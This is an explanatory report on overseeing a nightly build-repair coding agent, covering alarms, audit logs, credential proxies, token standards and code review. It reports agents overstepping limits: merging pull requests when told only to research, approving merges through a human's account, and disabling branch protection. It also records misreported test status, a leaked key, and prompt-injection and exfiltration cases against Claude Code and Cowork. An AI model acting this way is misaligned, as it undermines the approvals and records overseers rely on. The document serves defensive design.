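Each entry in a log can look reasonable even when the total is abnormal. Malhotra describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated failed test jobs and opened a separate thread for each one. The team tracked the number of threads per hour, and one morning it rose far above its usual level, which set off an alarm that paged the engineer on call. A single infrastructure fault had caused dozens of jobs to fail with the same error, and the agent had opened a thread for each.

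An alarm of this kind counts an agent's actions over a period and notifies someone when the count crosses a set level. In this case, the remedy was to add a short instruction telling the agent to look for a common cause before opening separate threads. When the pattern returned, the agent grouped the failures. Malhotra estimates that an instruction like this works about 80% of the time, so the alarm is still needed.

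Unlike a cap, a tripwire lets the action happen. Malhotra compares it to a smoke detector rather than a lock. A strict cap on investigations would have prevented the duplicates, but on another morning it might have blocked dozens of investigations into unrelated faults. The tripwire let the work continue while a person found out what was happening. With a tripwire, the company also doesn't need to know the right limit before seeing how the agent normally behaves.

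An alarm is little use against fast and irreversible damage. The deletions of the cluster's workloads and PocketOS's database each took less than two minutes, so anyone who received an alarm would probably have arrived too late. Actions that can do such damage need a cap or a second party's approval. Alarms suit actions that are easy to reverse, and they can also be set below a cap to give early warning.

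A mistake must also produce a signal to be detected. Malhotra's team lets an agent turn a skipped test back on, because if that is a mistake, the build fails and everyone can see it. Only a person may skip a test, because a wrongly skipped test lets a bug through while every check still passes.

If the company extends the build-repair agent to all 60 repositories, it should set a tripwire on the number that need repair in one night. If two usually fail and one night 15 do, the most likely cause is something they share, such as the package mirror. Another model can also read the records as they arrive and flag activity that a simple count would miss.

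### What the records miss

Encryption hides the contents of much network traffic. A firewall can usually record where a connection went, but to see what the agent sent, the company has to route the connection through a proxy that can decrypt it.

The company's records also cover only the systems it controls. If code from the agent's branch later runs on an outside server, or someone uses a token that the agent leaked, neither the company's harness nor its network will record it. The affected service may have its own log, but that log will attribute the action to the token's owner. Checking the service's state can reveal that something changed, even when nobody can tell how.

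Logging systems fail too. In another part of Zhao's example, the firm loses an hour of approval records while moving its storage. An email from that hour has no recorded approval, but this doesn't prove that nobody approved it. Zhao would leave the question undecided and report the lost log as a separate fault. An attacker could also make the agent flood the log with events, a problem that Shah and Kathrotia list as unsolved. For important actions, the company can have the proxy refuse any request it can't record.

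More detailed records create a privacy problem, because they may contain information about employees and customers. Silverlock argues that useful logging doesn't require storing every prompt and response, and that companies should limit who can read the log and how long they keep it. *aiAuthZ* lets a company delete personal data without breaking the chain that protects the log from alteration, because it calculates the chain from fingerprints of the contents. After the retention period, the system erases the encrypted contents and keeps the fingerprints, so the chain still passes its check. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key, which lets an auditor read three events out of a thousand without access to the rest.

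Finally, an alarm helps only if someone acts on it. In June 2026, one agent's run continued after an alert.

### Records and alarms for the nightly repair

GitHub logs its agents' activity at every boundary they cross, including the firewall, the proxy for model requests and the gateway for tools. The company can do much the same. The agent can't write to any of these records directly:

| What the company records | What writes the record | What the company can check |
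|---|---|---|
| Model calls and their cost | The harness, with the provider's bill as a second record | Spending per run |
| Pushes, pull requests and refusals | The proxy in front of the code-hosting service | What the agent tried to change |
| Network connections | The firewall around the test machine | Attempts to reach other destinations |
| Branches, pull requests and merges | The code-hosting service | What actually changed |
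| Test results, with the version and number of tests | The build server | Whether the repair passed, and whether any tests disappeared |

The agent's summary goes into the pull request, labelled as its account of the work. After each run, a small program compares the proxy's list of pull requests with the service's, and confirms that the build server tested the same version of the code that the pull request contains. It also compares the number of tests run before and after the repair. If the number drops from 412 to 411, the program adds a warning for the reviewer.

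Urgent alarms go to the engineer on call for the build system, who can pause the scheduler and revoke the run's token. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm within 15 minutes, software stops the run and pauses the scheduler. An attempt to merge or to reach another repository triggers an urgent alarm even though the proxy refuses it, because the task never requires either. A pull request that the proxy didn't record or a gap in the logs also triggers one. Less urgent events, such as a run reaching its $20 limit, go into a morning summary for the repository's maintainers.

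## Can an agent work without holding credentials?

The build-repair agent uses three services that require credentials: the model provider, the code-hosting service and the package mirror. The agent doesn't have to see these credentials, because another program can add them to each request after it leaves the agent's machine.

According to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), agents in practice use whatever keys are already on the developer's machine. These are usually bearer secrets, which anyone with a copy can use from any computer to do everything the keys permit. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that offer tools to agents. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a service give a program limited access without sharing a password.

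### How keys leak from agents

An agent can be tricked into handing over a key. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. The prompt included a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's access to files and network connections would have stopped this.

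Agents also leak keys by accident. In one test from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which sets long tasks for agents that operate computers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and push it to a code-hosting service. It received full marks, but it also pushed a fake key that the testers had planted in the project, even though it had come across the key during the run.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most careful figures in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*. They sampled 17,022 skills, which people install to extend their agents, and ran 3,156 suspicious ones with Claude Code on isolated machines containing fake keys. After reviewing the results by hand, they found that 520 skills (3.1%) leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 were carelessly written.

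Most of the faults in the careless skills (1,007 of 1,371) exposed sensitive values in output, typically through debugging messages the developer forgot to remove. An ordinary program shows such messages on the developer's screen, but an agent's harness adds them to the prompt, and planted instructions can then lead the model to repeat them. Another common fault was a key written directly into the skill. Developers removed many of these keys after Chen and colleagues reported them, but the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Each test run lasted at most two minutes, so the study could have missed slower leaks.

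GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets. The number of commits grew by 43% over the same period, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Commits made with Claude Code's help leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool for the whole gap, because developers decide what to push. The projects may also differ, since people may use agents more often for new software that connects to many services.

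GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in Model Context Protocol configuration files, and 2,117 of them still worked. Popular setup guides often tell people to put keys in these files.

None of these figures measures the chance that a build-repair agent will leak a key on a given night. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that no benchmark measures leaks under realistic build conditions, and that scanning repositories can miss a key that appears only in temporary output. Keeping the key away from the agent prevents it from leaking the key into either place, however common such leaks are.

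### One request through a proxy

Suppose the build-repair agent is ready to open its second pull request. With a credential proxy, the request goes through five steps:

1. The agent requests the operation "open a pull request" and supplies the repository, the repair branch, the branch to merge into and a title. It sends no key.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the agent's machine, identifies the run and checks the request against the task's rules. The repository must be the right one, the source must be a repair branch, and the run must have opened fewer than three pull requests.
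3. The proxy looks up the credential and writes it into the request, replacing any credential that the agent supplied.
4. It forwards the request to the code-hosting service, which receives an ordinary authenticated request.
5. When the reply arrives, the proxy removes anything the agent doesn't need and returns the pull request's number and address.

Some programs won't start without a key. Docker's *Credentials* describes giving such programs a placeholder in Docker sandboxes, which the proxy replaces with the real key. Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment for Claude Code deployments that need extra security.

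*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this arrangement at a healthcare company, which runs a separate proxy container beside each agent. An earlier audit had found keys in shell start-up files, project folders and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. The proxy now holds the keys for the model, the code-hosting service and the cloud provider. It also restricts the rate, destination and size of requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, but can't steal a key to use later from another machine.

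### A long-lived key, a short-lived key or none

The company can issue a key that works for one task and expires soon afterwards. This is a middle option between leaving a key in the agent's environment and withholding it completely.

| What the agent holds | What a thief could do with it | What the company has to run |
|---|---|---|
| A long-lived key | Use everything the key permits, from anywhere, until someone revokes it | Nothing extra at first, but it must find and replace leaked keys |
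| A short-lived key for the task | Use the task's permissions until the key expires | A service that issues keys |
| No key | Nothing after the run, though a hijacked agent can still send requests during it | A proxy that can handle each service's requests |

*AI Identity* (2026) describes vaults, programs that store credentials and give the agent only a reference to each one. When the agent presents a reference, the vault either makes the call itself or returns a short-lived key for that call. The company can choose between these two methods for each service. Returning a key is easier when the agent needs to send a lot of data, because the data doesn't have to pass through the vault. But the agent then holds a key that an attacker could steal and use before it expires.

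### Two standards for short-lived keys

When an agent uses its user's own token, the service can't tell the agent from the user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), published by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in January 2020, sets out a standard solution. The agent service presents its own credential and the user's token to an authorisation server, which issues a new token naming both parties. For the nightly repair, the token would identify the agent as acting for the engineer responsible for repairs. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, another exchange can add the sub-agent's name and keep the earlier ones.

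The new token can also be narrower than the old one, for example by covering only one service or one kind of operation, but the standard doesn't require this. As Silverlock points out, the authorisation server's policy determines what it issues, so a company that exchanges one broad token for another gets a better record without limiting access any further.

The second standard makes a stolen token useless by itself. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, known as RFC 9449, defined it in 2023. The harness creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the harness then sends a proof:

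proof = signature over (method, address, time, unique number, fingerprint of the token)

The method is the type of web request, such as GET for reading or POST for submitting data. The service checks that the signature comes from the key whose fingerprint is in the token, and it can refuse a reused proof. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce a valid proof without the private key.

The proof leaves out the request body, the query parameters in the address and the arguments of the tool call, but the body often determines what the request does. When the agent opens a pull request, for example, the method and address are the same whether it targets the main branch or a release branch. The body names the branch, so the same proof would fit both versions. Silverlock therefore calls for the harness to finalize the complete request before checking it, and to send exactly the version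 it checked.

### How GitHub keeps the tokens apart

GitHub's ordinary build service runs everything in a job inside one trust domain. Every process, including an agent and any program it starts, can read the keys stored in environment variables and configuration files. GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on the same service but splits the job into containers, which are isolated compartments on one machine.

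The agent runs in a container without any tokens. A proxy in a second container holds the token for the model provider and forwards the agent's model calls. A gateway in a third container starts the tool servers, each in its own container, and controls their credentials, including the token for reading the repository. A firewall restricts the agent's other connections. The agent also can't use the repository token to make changes, because GitHub queues its proposed changes until the agent exits.

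GitHub's *Security Architecture* says that a flaw in the firewall, the gateway or the container isolation software could defeat the protections built on top of them. It also says that the model proxy should not be relied on to tell apart the programs inside the agent's container. A test script that the agent downloads could therefore call the model at the company's expense without going through the harness, so the model proxy should also enforce the build-repair agent's $20 limit.

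GitHub describes a "fundamental trade-off" between security and usefulness for agents without secrets. Many coding agents fail in a plain container. Copying every compiler and script into the container would repeat setup that the build service has already done, and the firewall would have to allow more download destinations. GitHub instead lets the agent read but not change the host machine's files, and covers selected folders with empty ones.

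That compromise brings back some of the risk. GitHub's mode for agents that need more access to the host lets them read and write the host's home folder, where many programs save credentials. A company that uses this mode should start each run on a fresh machine and check that the folder contains no credentials.

### A test of one vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (September 2026), Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested a vault that makes authenticated calls for agents. The agent's code receives only the names of connectors, each representing an outside service. When the code calls that service, the vault adds the key.

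The researchers ran two experiments, each with one connector, and decided beforehand what result each check should give. In the GitHub experiment, the code requested the logged-in user's details without supplying a credential and received them, which showed that the vault was authenticating the request. Without such a check, a sandbox with no network connection would have looked secure.

In the remaining checks, the researchers looked for ways the key might leak. They searched the sandbox's environment variables, its usual locations for credential files and the headers of its outgoing requests. They also contacted three services that repeat whatever they receive, and none returned a key. OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of authentication, so the vault had not attached the GitHub key to a request for a different company. Two internal addresses where cloud machines can get credentials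 did not respond.

All 16 security checks, across seven categories, gave the expected result. The second connector, for a service that supplies economic data, didn't work because the vault put the key in a request header when the service expected it in the address. No key leaked, but the agent couldn't get the data.

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic, which makes the vault. They tested it in their own account with checks they chose themselves, and only one connector completed an authenticated request. They did not test redirected requests, the renewal of expiring tokens or the vault's own storage. The evaluation is good evidence that the mechanism can work in simple cases, but much weaker evidence that the vault would withstand a determined attack.

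The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The score for a user pasting a key into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too much access fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgement, not measurements, but with the second they acknowledge a weakness in their own product. If the key behind the connector can delete a repository, the agent may be able to do so without seeing the key.

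### Misusing access without seeing the key

A proxy that adds a credential to every request protects the credential but does little to limit what the agent can do. If PocketOS had put its hosting token behind such a proxy, the agent could still have sent a request to delete the database, and the proxy would have authenticated it. To prevent this, the proxy also has to check whether the task calls for that operation on that resource.

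Hagverdiyev's *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) measured how much that judgement helps. In 128 invented scenarios, a model received an ordinary task, such as summarising a file, and then read planted text with a different instruction, such as deleting the file. Hagverdiyev recorded the model's next request and submitted it under four kinds of authorisation. Because the request was the same each time, any difference in the outcome came from the authorisation.

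Five small models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With a broad token, the services carried out 1,649 of them, and most of the rest failed for unrelated reasons. The services carried out a harmful request in 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. With a token limited to the task's operations and resources, they carried out none and refused no request that the task permitted.

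Adding proof of possession to the limited token did not change the number of harmful requests, because every one came from the token's rightful holder. In separate checks, the proof did stop the use of a stolen token. The company therefore needs both proof of possession to guard against theft and limits on operations and resources to guard against misuse.

Hagverdiyev wrote the correct permissions for every scenario in advance, so a working check should let through zero harmful requests. The result doesn't measure how well a company would write its own rules, but it does show that the check can contain a model that has already followed a planted instruction. After a refusal, the models usually went on to do something safe, at rates from 54% to 100%.

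Rules about operations and resources still allow some misuse. In an earlier trial, an agent paid a legitimate bill twice because its permissions didn't limit the number of payments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) similarly criticizes ordinary OAuth permissions for covering a kind of operation but not the particular inputs a task implies. For example, a permission to send payments doesn't restrict the recipient or amount. A proxy can check those details if someone has specified them, and a budget can limit repetition.

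An outside researcher reported a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, that could expose a user's documents without exposing their credentials. The proxy checked only the destination of each request, and Anthropic's own service was on the allowlist because the agent couldn't run without it. A planted file could therefore lead the agent to upload the documents to an attacker's account at that service, using a key the attacker supplied. Anthropic changed the proxy so that it accepts only the credential issued for the current session.

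A proxy that replaces the agent's credentials, as in the third step above, closes this route as long as all traffic to the service passes through it.

### The proxy as a target

Moving keys out of 60 agents and into one proxy leaves fewer places to defend, but an attacker who breaks into the proxy can get all the keys at once. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 case in which Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets its customers had stored there. It advised the affected users to replace their credentials.

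A proxy for model calls has access to the agent's messages as well as its keys. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines the routers that many agents use to reach model providers. A router handles every prompt, reply and tool call in plain text, and the agent cannot tell whether a reply came from the model unchanged. Someone who controlled the router could alter a tool call on its way back, and a coding agent would run the altered command with the developer's permissions.

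Companies also tend to write this software themselves. Anthropic reports that the established isolation software in its products proved dependable, while its custom proxy failed. If it can, a company should probably use a widely tested proxy and keep its own additions small.

Ganesan proposes keeping nothing in the proxy that a thief could copy. Each agent gets a separate key for each service, stored in a security chip that can sign requests but never releases the key. A person signs a statement of what the agent may do and until when, using a passkey, the kind of login that a phone unlocks with a fingerprint. The software running the agent takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't get a signature for a different service. The person must approve each of the riskiest actions.

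Ganesan has not built a full implementation, and the design doesn't cover an attacker who has administrator rights on the developer's machine. Services that don't support this kind of signature would still need an ordinary token from a broker, and someone could steal that token. For now, most companies can do more by shortening the life of the keys behind the proxy and narrowing what those keys permit.

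### Credentials for the nightly repair

The company can run the build-repair agent without giving it any of the three credentials. It uses a separate proxy for each service, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the others:

| Service | Credential behind the proxy | What the proxy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | A temporary credential for the nightly job | The permitted model and the $20 limit |
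| Code-hosting service | A one-hour token for the one repository | The operation, both branches, and the number of pushes and pull requests |
| Package mirror | A read-only credential | That the request is a download |

A scheduled Claude Code workflow on GitHub can authenticate with either a stored key or Anthropic's Workload Identity Federation. With federation, the build service confirms the job's identity and Anthropic issues a temporary credential, so the company has no permanent model key that could be lost.

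If a repair takes longer than the hour its token lasts, the proxy can request a second token without interrupting the agent, and revoke it when the run ends. Requesting tokens requires a long-lived key, which the company keeps in a separate service that issues tokens only for this repository. A thief who copied the proxy's token could then use it for at most an hour.

The token needs permission to write to the repository, and that permission isn't limited to repair branches, so the proxy refuses pushes to any other branch. The company should also protect the main branch in the code-hosting service's settings, so that a mistake in the proxy's rules doesn't let the agent change it.

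Some tests need a login that a web proxy can't supply, such as a database password. The company can give those tests a temporary database filled with invented data. Its password should work nowhere else, because the agent can read it.

Before the first real run, an engineer can repeat some of the checks from the vault evaluation. A script on the test machine searches for keys, tries to open a pull request in another repository and tries to merge one. It should find no keys, and the proxy should refuse both requests. The engineer can also plant a fake key in the copy of the code, as the testers did in *OSWorld 2.0*, and then search the agent's branch, pull request and logs for it. If the fake key turns up, a real key left in the repository could have leaked the same way.

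## Does review of proposed changes keep pace with agents?

When the build-repair agent opens a pull request, the main branch stays unchanged, and the company can test the proposal, ask for corrections or reject it. Software teams worked this way long before agents, so the control needs few new tools. But Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up without anyone planning for it because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Reviewers no longer have that advantage, since an agent now writes a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

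### From a finished repair to a merged one

A pull request limits an agent most when the work goes through these steps:

1. The agent edits a copy of the repository and runs tests there.
2. Software outside the agent holds its requests to change anything else until the run ends.
3. Ordinary programs check the held requests against fixed rules.
4. The build server tests the exact version that the agent proposes.
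5. Someone other than the author reviews and approves that version.
6. The code-hosting service merges it, with a permission the agent never had.

The agent needs no standing credential for this, because it finishes its work before any lasting change is made. Merging requires write access to the main branch, but the service uses that access only after confirming the approval and the test results.

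Changes should merge into the main branch one at a time, because two changes that each pass their tests alone can fail when combined. Suppose one repair goes back to an older version of a package, and another starts using a function that only the newer version contains. Each passes when tested alone against the main branch, but the tests fail when both are applied. A merge queue catches this by testing each change on top of everything merged before it. It would merge the first repair, test the second on top of it, and send the second back.

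A strict queue tests changes one at a time, so if the tests run for 20 minutes, it can merge at most 72 changes a day. Anthropic merged about 2,500 a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). At that volume, a company has to test changes in groups or run some of the tests after merging but before release. A strict queue is fast enough for one repository with a few repairs a night.

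### How GitHub holds an agent's writes

GitHub calls its version of the second and third steps "safe outputs" and describes it in detail in the *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft from October. The agent has only read permission. When it calls the tool for opening a pull request, the tool checks the form of the request and adds a line to a file. After the agent exits, the build service passes the file to a separate job, which has write permission but doesn't run the agent. GitHub recommends giving each such job only the permissions it needs, so that a job for creating issues can't open pull requests.

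The second job handles the requests in a fixed order:

1. It checks that each request has the right format for its kind of write.
2. It counts the requests of each kind and compares the count with the author's maximum.
3. It cleans the text, removing hidden commands and anything that looks like a credential.
4. It removes links to sites outside the allowlist, if the author has set one.
5. It checks that any other repository named in a request is on a list of permitted targets.
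6. It fills in references to items that don't exist yet, such as an issue the same run is about to create.
7. It sends the request to GitHub.

A request that fails any of the first six checks never reaches the seventh step. If the agent queues four pull requests when the limit is three, the job rejects all four, whereas the company's own proxy would let the first three through. GitHub's rule loses more good work, but a run that exceeds its limit may have gone wrong earlier, and a program that only counts proposals can't identify the good ones.

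An author can also try a workflow in a preview mode, which changes nothing and reports what the workflow would have done. In normal use, each item the agent creates has a link to the run that produced it, so a reviewer can look up the logs.

GitHub lists the risks that remain. An agent may stay within every limit and still write something plausible but wrong for the situation. A secret in an unfamiliar format may get past the filter. Anyone who can change the workflow's source file can change its rules, unless the repository protects that file too. The fixed checks also can't determine whether a repair makes sense.

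### Which actions need a second key

If people had to approve every action, they would spend their days approving trivial ones. Malhotra uses two criteria to choose which actions need approval. The first is whether a mistake would be easy to notice. The agents on Malhotra's team may therefore re-enable a skipped test but not skip one, because only a wrongly re-enabled test makes the build fail.

The second is the undo test, which checks whether the agent can restore the previous state by itself and how much harm a mistake would do. If the agent can reverse the action and the company could tolerate the damage, the system logs the action and lets it go ahead. Otherwise the action requires a second key held by another party, and the log should record why that party used it.

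A company needs to ask both whether a mistake would be noticed and whether it could be reversed, because asking only one can miss a dangerous action. The deletion of 200 workloads was obvious, but nobody could restore a training job that hadn't saved its progress. Skipping a test is easy to reverse, but only if someone realises it was a mistake.

Malhotra applies the undo test to new features that a company can switch on for some users and not others. The agent may switch a feature on in the test environment and for employees, read the bug reports, and switch it off again. It can propose releasing the feature to customers, but the release requires a separate key with permission for production. The team needed only two keys with different permissions, not a new login system.

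The same division works outside code whenever the agent can prepare an action in full and leave someone else to carry it out:

| Work | What the agent prepares | How a mistake comes to light | Can the agent undo it? | Who completes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | A plan that lists what it will create, change and delete | A deletion soon breaks something; an unneeded server may run unnoticed | It can remove a new server but may not be able to restore deleted data | Software, for small additions within a budget; an engineer, for the rest |
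| Feature release | A working feature, already on for employees | Bug reports | Yes, until customers have used it | The holder of the production key |
| Outgoing message | A draft with fixed recipients and attachments | Often only a complaint | No | The person in whose name it goes out |
| Payment | The payee, the amount and the invoice it settles | Sometimes only when someone reconciles the accounts | Only if the payee sends the money back | Someone in finance |

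The approver's key should authorize exactly the changes the approver saw. For infrastructure, the software should apply the saved plan rather than calculate a new one. A plan would have shown the owner of the DN42 agent five large servers before Amazon began charging for them.

### When an agent uses both keys

Requiring approval from a second account gives no protection if the agent can use that account too. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this happened at Bashi AI, a London startup with a three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a security audit, so its code-hosting service required an approval from an account other than the author's. Between July and October 2026, the company merged 786 pull requests, and agents were involved in at least 657 of them.

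From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine bot updates, had such an approval and had passed the required tests. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to the agents, and no record shows which. An auditor would have read all 71 as approvals by the technical lead.

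Agents using the same account could also change the rules. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during an emergency the company had recorded, scripts repeatedly switched enforcement off for one merge at a time. With enforcement off, one script read the wrong status and recorded that four merges had passed their tests when they hadn't. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. Manji learned of the merges from a routine query rather than from the agent's report.

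An approval also has to apply to one exact version. Once the company enforced its rule, the service cancelled 106 approvals, affecting a quarter of the pull requests, because the proposals had changed after reviewers approved them. The service can't detect conditions attached to an approval. An engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", and both went through without it being met. Manji concludes that a reviewer with a condition should request changes and approve only after the author has made them.

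Agents need separate accounts, but these aren't enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. Manji suggests a file that lists only people as owners of the code, a rule that only an owner's approval counts, and settings that only people can change. An agent can then comment on a change but can't give the required approval. Manji's percentage comes from one very small team, but any company whose agents work through employees' accounts could have the same gap without seeing it in its records.

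### How much review agents' changes get

Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb used to review every contributor's work carefully, because opening a pull request took real effort and showed commitment to the project. Lamb had to stop doing this when most new pull requests seemed to come from short prompts that took almost no effort to write.

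*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports similar pressure at companies. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

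Reviews also take longer. A Harvard working paper, reported by Cross (2026) in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, found that review time rose by 49% at firms using coding agents, while the amount of code rose by at most 30%. Reviewers at those firms formally requested changes nearly twice as often as before. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

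AI review hasn't clearly made it easier for developers to keep up with proposed changes. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI review liked it and thought their reviews were faster, but they had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't use it. This doesn't prove that AI review fails to help, because the teams with the longest queues may have been the most eager to adopt it.

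It is easy to exaggerate how many of these changes go unread. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. But many of those came from repositories with different habits. When Duma and colleagues compared agents' and people's proposals within the same repositories, most of the difference disappeared:

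| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Review by AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review in which a person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People's comments in those reviews differed more. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with 2% of their comments on people's pull requests.

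Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, looked only at pull requests that projects had merged. The share of agents' pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the usual rate for people's pull requests. However, for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at them was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

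Agents also lack the right to merge their own changes, which many developers have. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agents' and people's proposals in five repositories, where almost all the agents' proposals came from the coding agent Devin. Projects merged 41% of the agents' proposals and 80% of people's. Once someone other than the author had approved a change, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%. The gap came partly from changes that nobody had approved. Of these, 61% of people's were merged, usually by their authors, but only 12% of agents' were. Withholding the right to merge therefore limits which of agents' changes are accepted, even in projects that don't require approval for everyone.

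### Should people stop reading the code?

Some engineers argue that human review was never a strong safeguard and that automated tests should replace it. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found far fewer defects after 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, or when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* found that 62% of approvals contained no words, in a sample of 77,949 merged pull requests. Reviewers may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but 509 approvals came sooner than anyone could have read the change. Both companies sell products for managing code or its review.

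In *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, Bakker (2026) proposes making the developer who opens a pull request responsible for checking it, with an agent's help, before anyone else sees it. Few obvious bugs should then remain for a colleague to find, and many changes need no second reader. This works less well for a nightly repair, because no developer has checked the change before it arrives.

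In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) argues that a team should ask what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it, not whether a person read it. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. After the pull request opens, several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate program then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, and changes to some parts of the code always need a person. New features go to employees before customers.

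Between June and September, the team's merges more than doubled and the share it had to reverse fell by over 40%. These are the company's own figures for its own product, and they don't show that the total number of mistakes fell. If merges had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes than before. A team also reverses only the mistakes it notices, so the figure is least informative about mistakes that are hard to notice.

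Meta lets software approve and merge changes that the software rates as low-risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports hundreds of thousands of such changes. Meta reversed them a third as often as its other changes, and they caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Because the software selects the safer changes, these lower rates mainly show that it can recognise them, not that it reviews as well as a person. Meta later relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile and saw no decline in safety, which is stronger evidence for automated review than the lower rates are.

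Tests can't fully replace reviewers, because they check only what someone thought to test. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or hides a symptom without fixing its cause. A build-repair agent is especially likely to hide symptoms, since its task is to make a failing build pass. Testing capacity is also limited. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's automated test jobs increased 25-fold in six months.

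The two engineers who reviewed code at Bashi AI described when their reviews helped. One ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed on the build server. The other found review useful for trying boundary values, but of little use when it meant reading the change "on its own, like a model would". These are only two people, but their experience suggests that it is sensible to have agents and tests do the line-by-line checking while a person compares the change with its purpose and with real data.

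Most of these teams still have people review the changes that matter most. The Claude Code team reviews critical changes by hand, according to Willison, even though an agent lands 65% of its product pull requests. But critical changes can be hard to recognise. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login to a production service. Anthropic's AI reviewer, which it sells, caught the problem. In internal use, the reviewer reported problems in 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with under 50, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as wrong. Anthropic doesn't say how many problems the reviewer missed. When a company decides which changes people should review, it should therefore consider what the code controls, not only how many lines have changed.

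### What a proposed change leaves out

A pull request shows how the files differ between two versions, but not which commands the agent ran, which files it read or which addresses it contacted. An agent could send the company's code to a stranger and then propose a correct two-line fix. The reviewer would see only the fix, so the access list, the spending and time limits, and the independent records have to limit or document the agent's other actions.

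Some changed files don't appear either. Docker's *Workspace trust* warns about Git hooks, small programs that the version-control system Git runs when a developer commits or pushes. The usual comparison of versions leaves out the folder that holds them. An agent working directly in a developer's project folder can alter a hook, which then runs with the developer's permissions at the next commit. Putting the agent on a separate branch doesn't prevent this, because it can still reach the whole repository. Docker also warns about build files and editor settings, which can run code when someone builds the project or merely opens it.

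Testing a proposal needs limits too, because the build server usually runs the agent's code before anyone has read it. The server should keep its secrets away from these tests and run them on a temporary machine with a time limit and the same network restrictions as the agent. A reviewer who wants to try the repair should use a similar machine, because on their own laptop the code could use every saved login.

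Merging a change removes some of these protections, because the next build of the main branch may run the same code with the keys that publish releases. Reviewers should therefore look carefully at any script the build calls, even if the repair changes only one line of it.

### Reviewing the nightly repair

The company can make its proxy hold the agent's pull requests until the run ends, as GitHub does. Pushes to repair branches still go through at once, so the build server can test them. After the run, a program checks the held requests and assigns each one a level of review:

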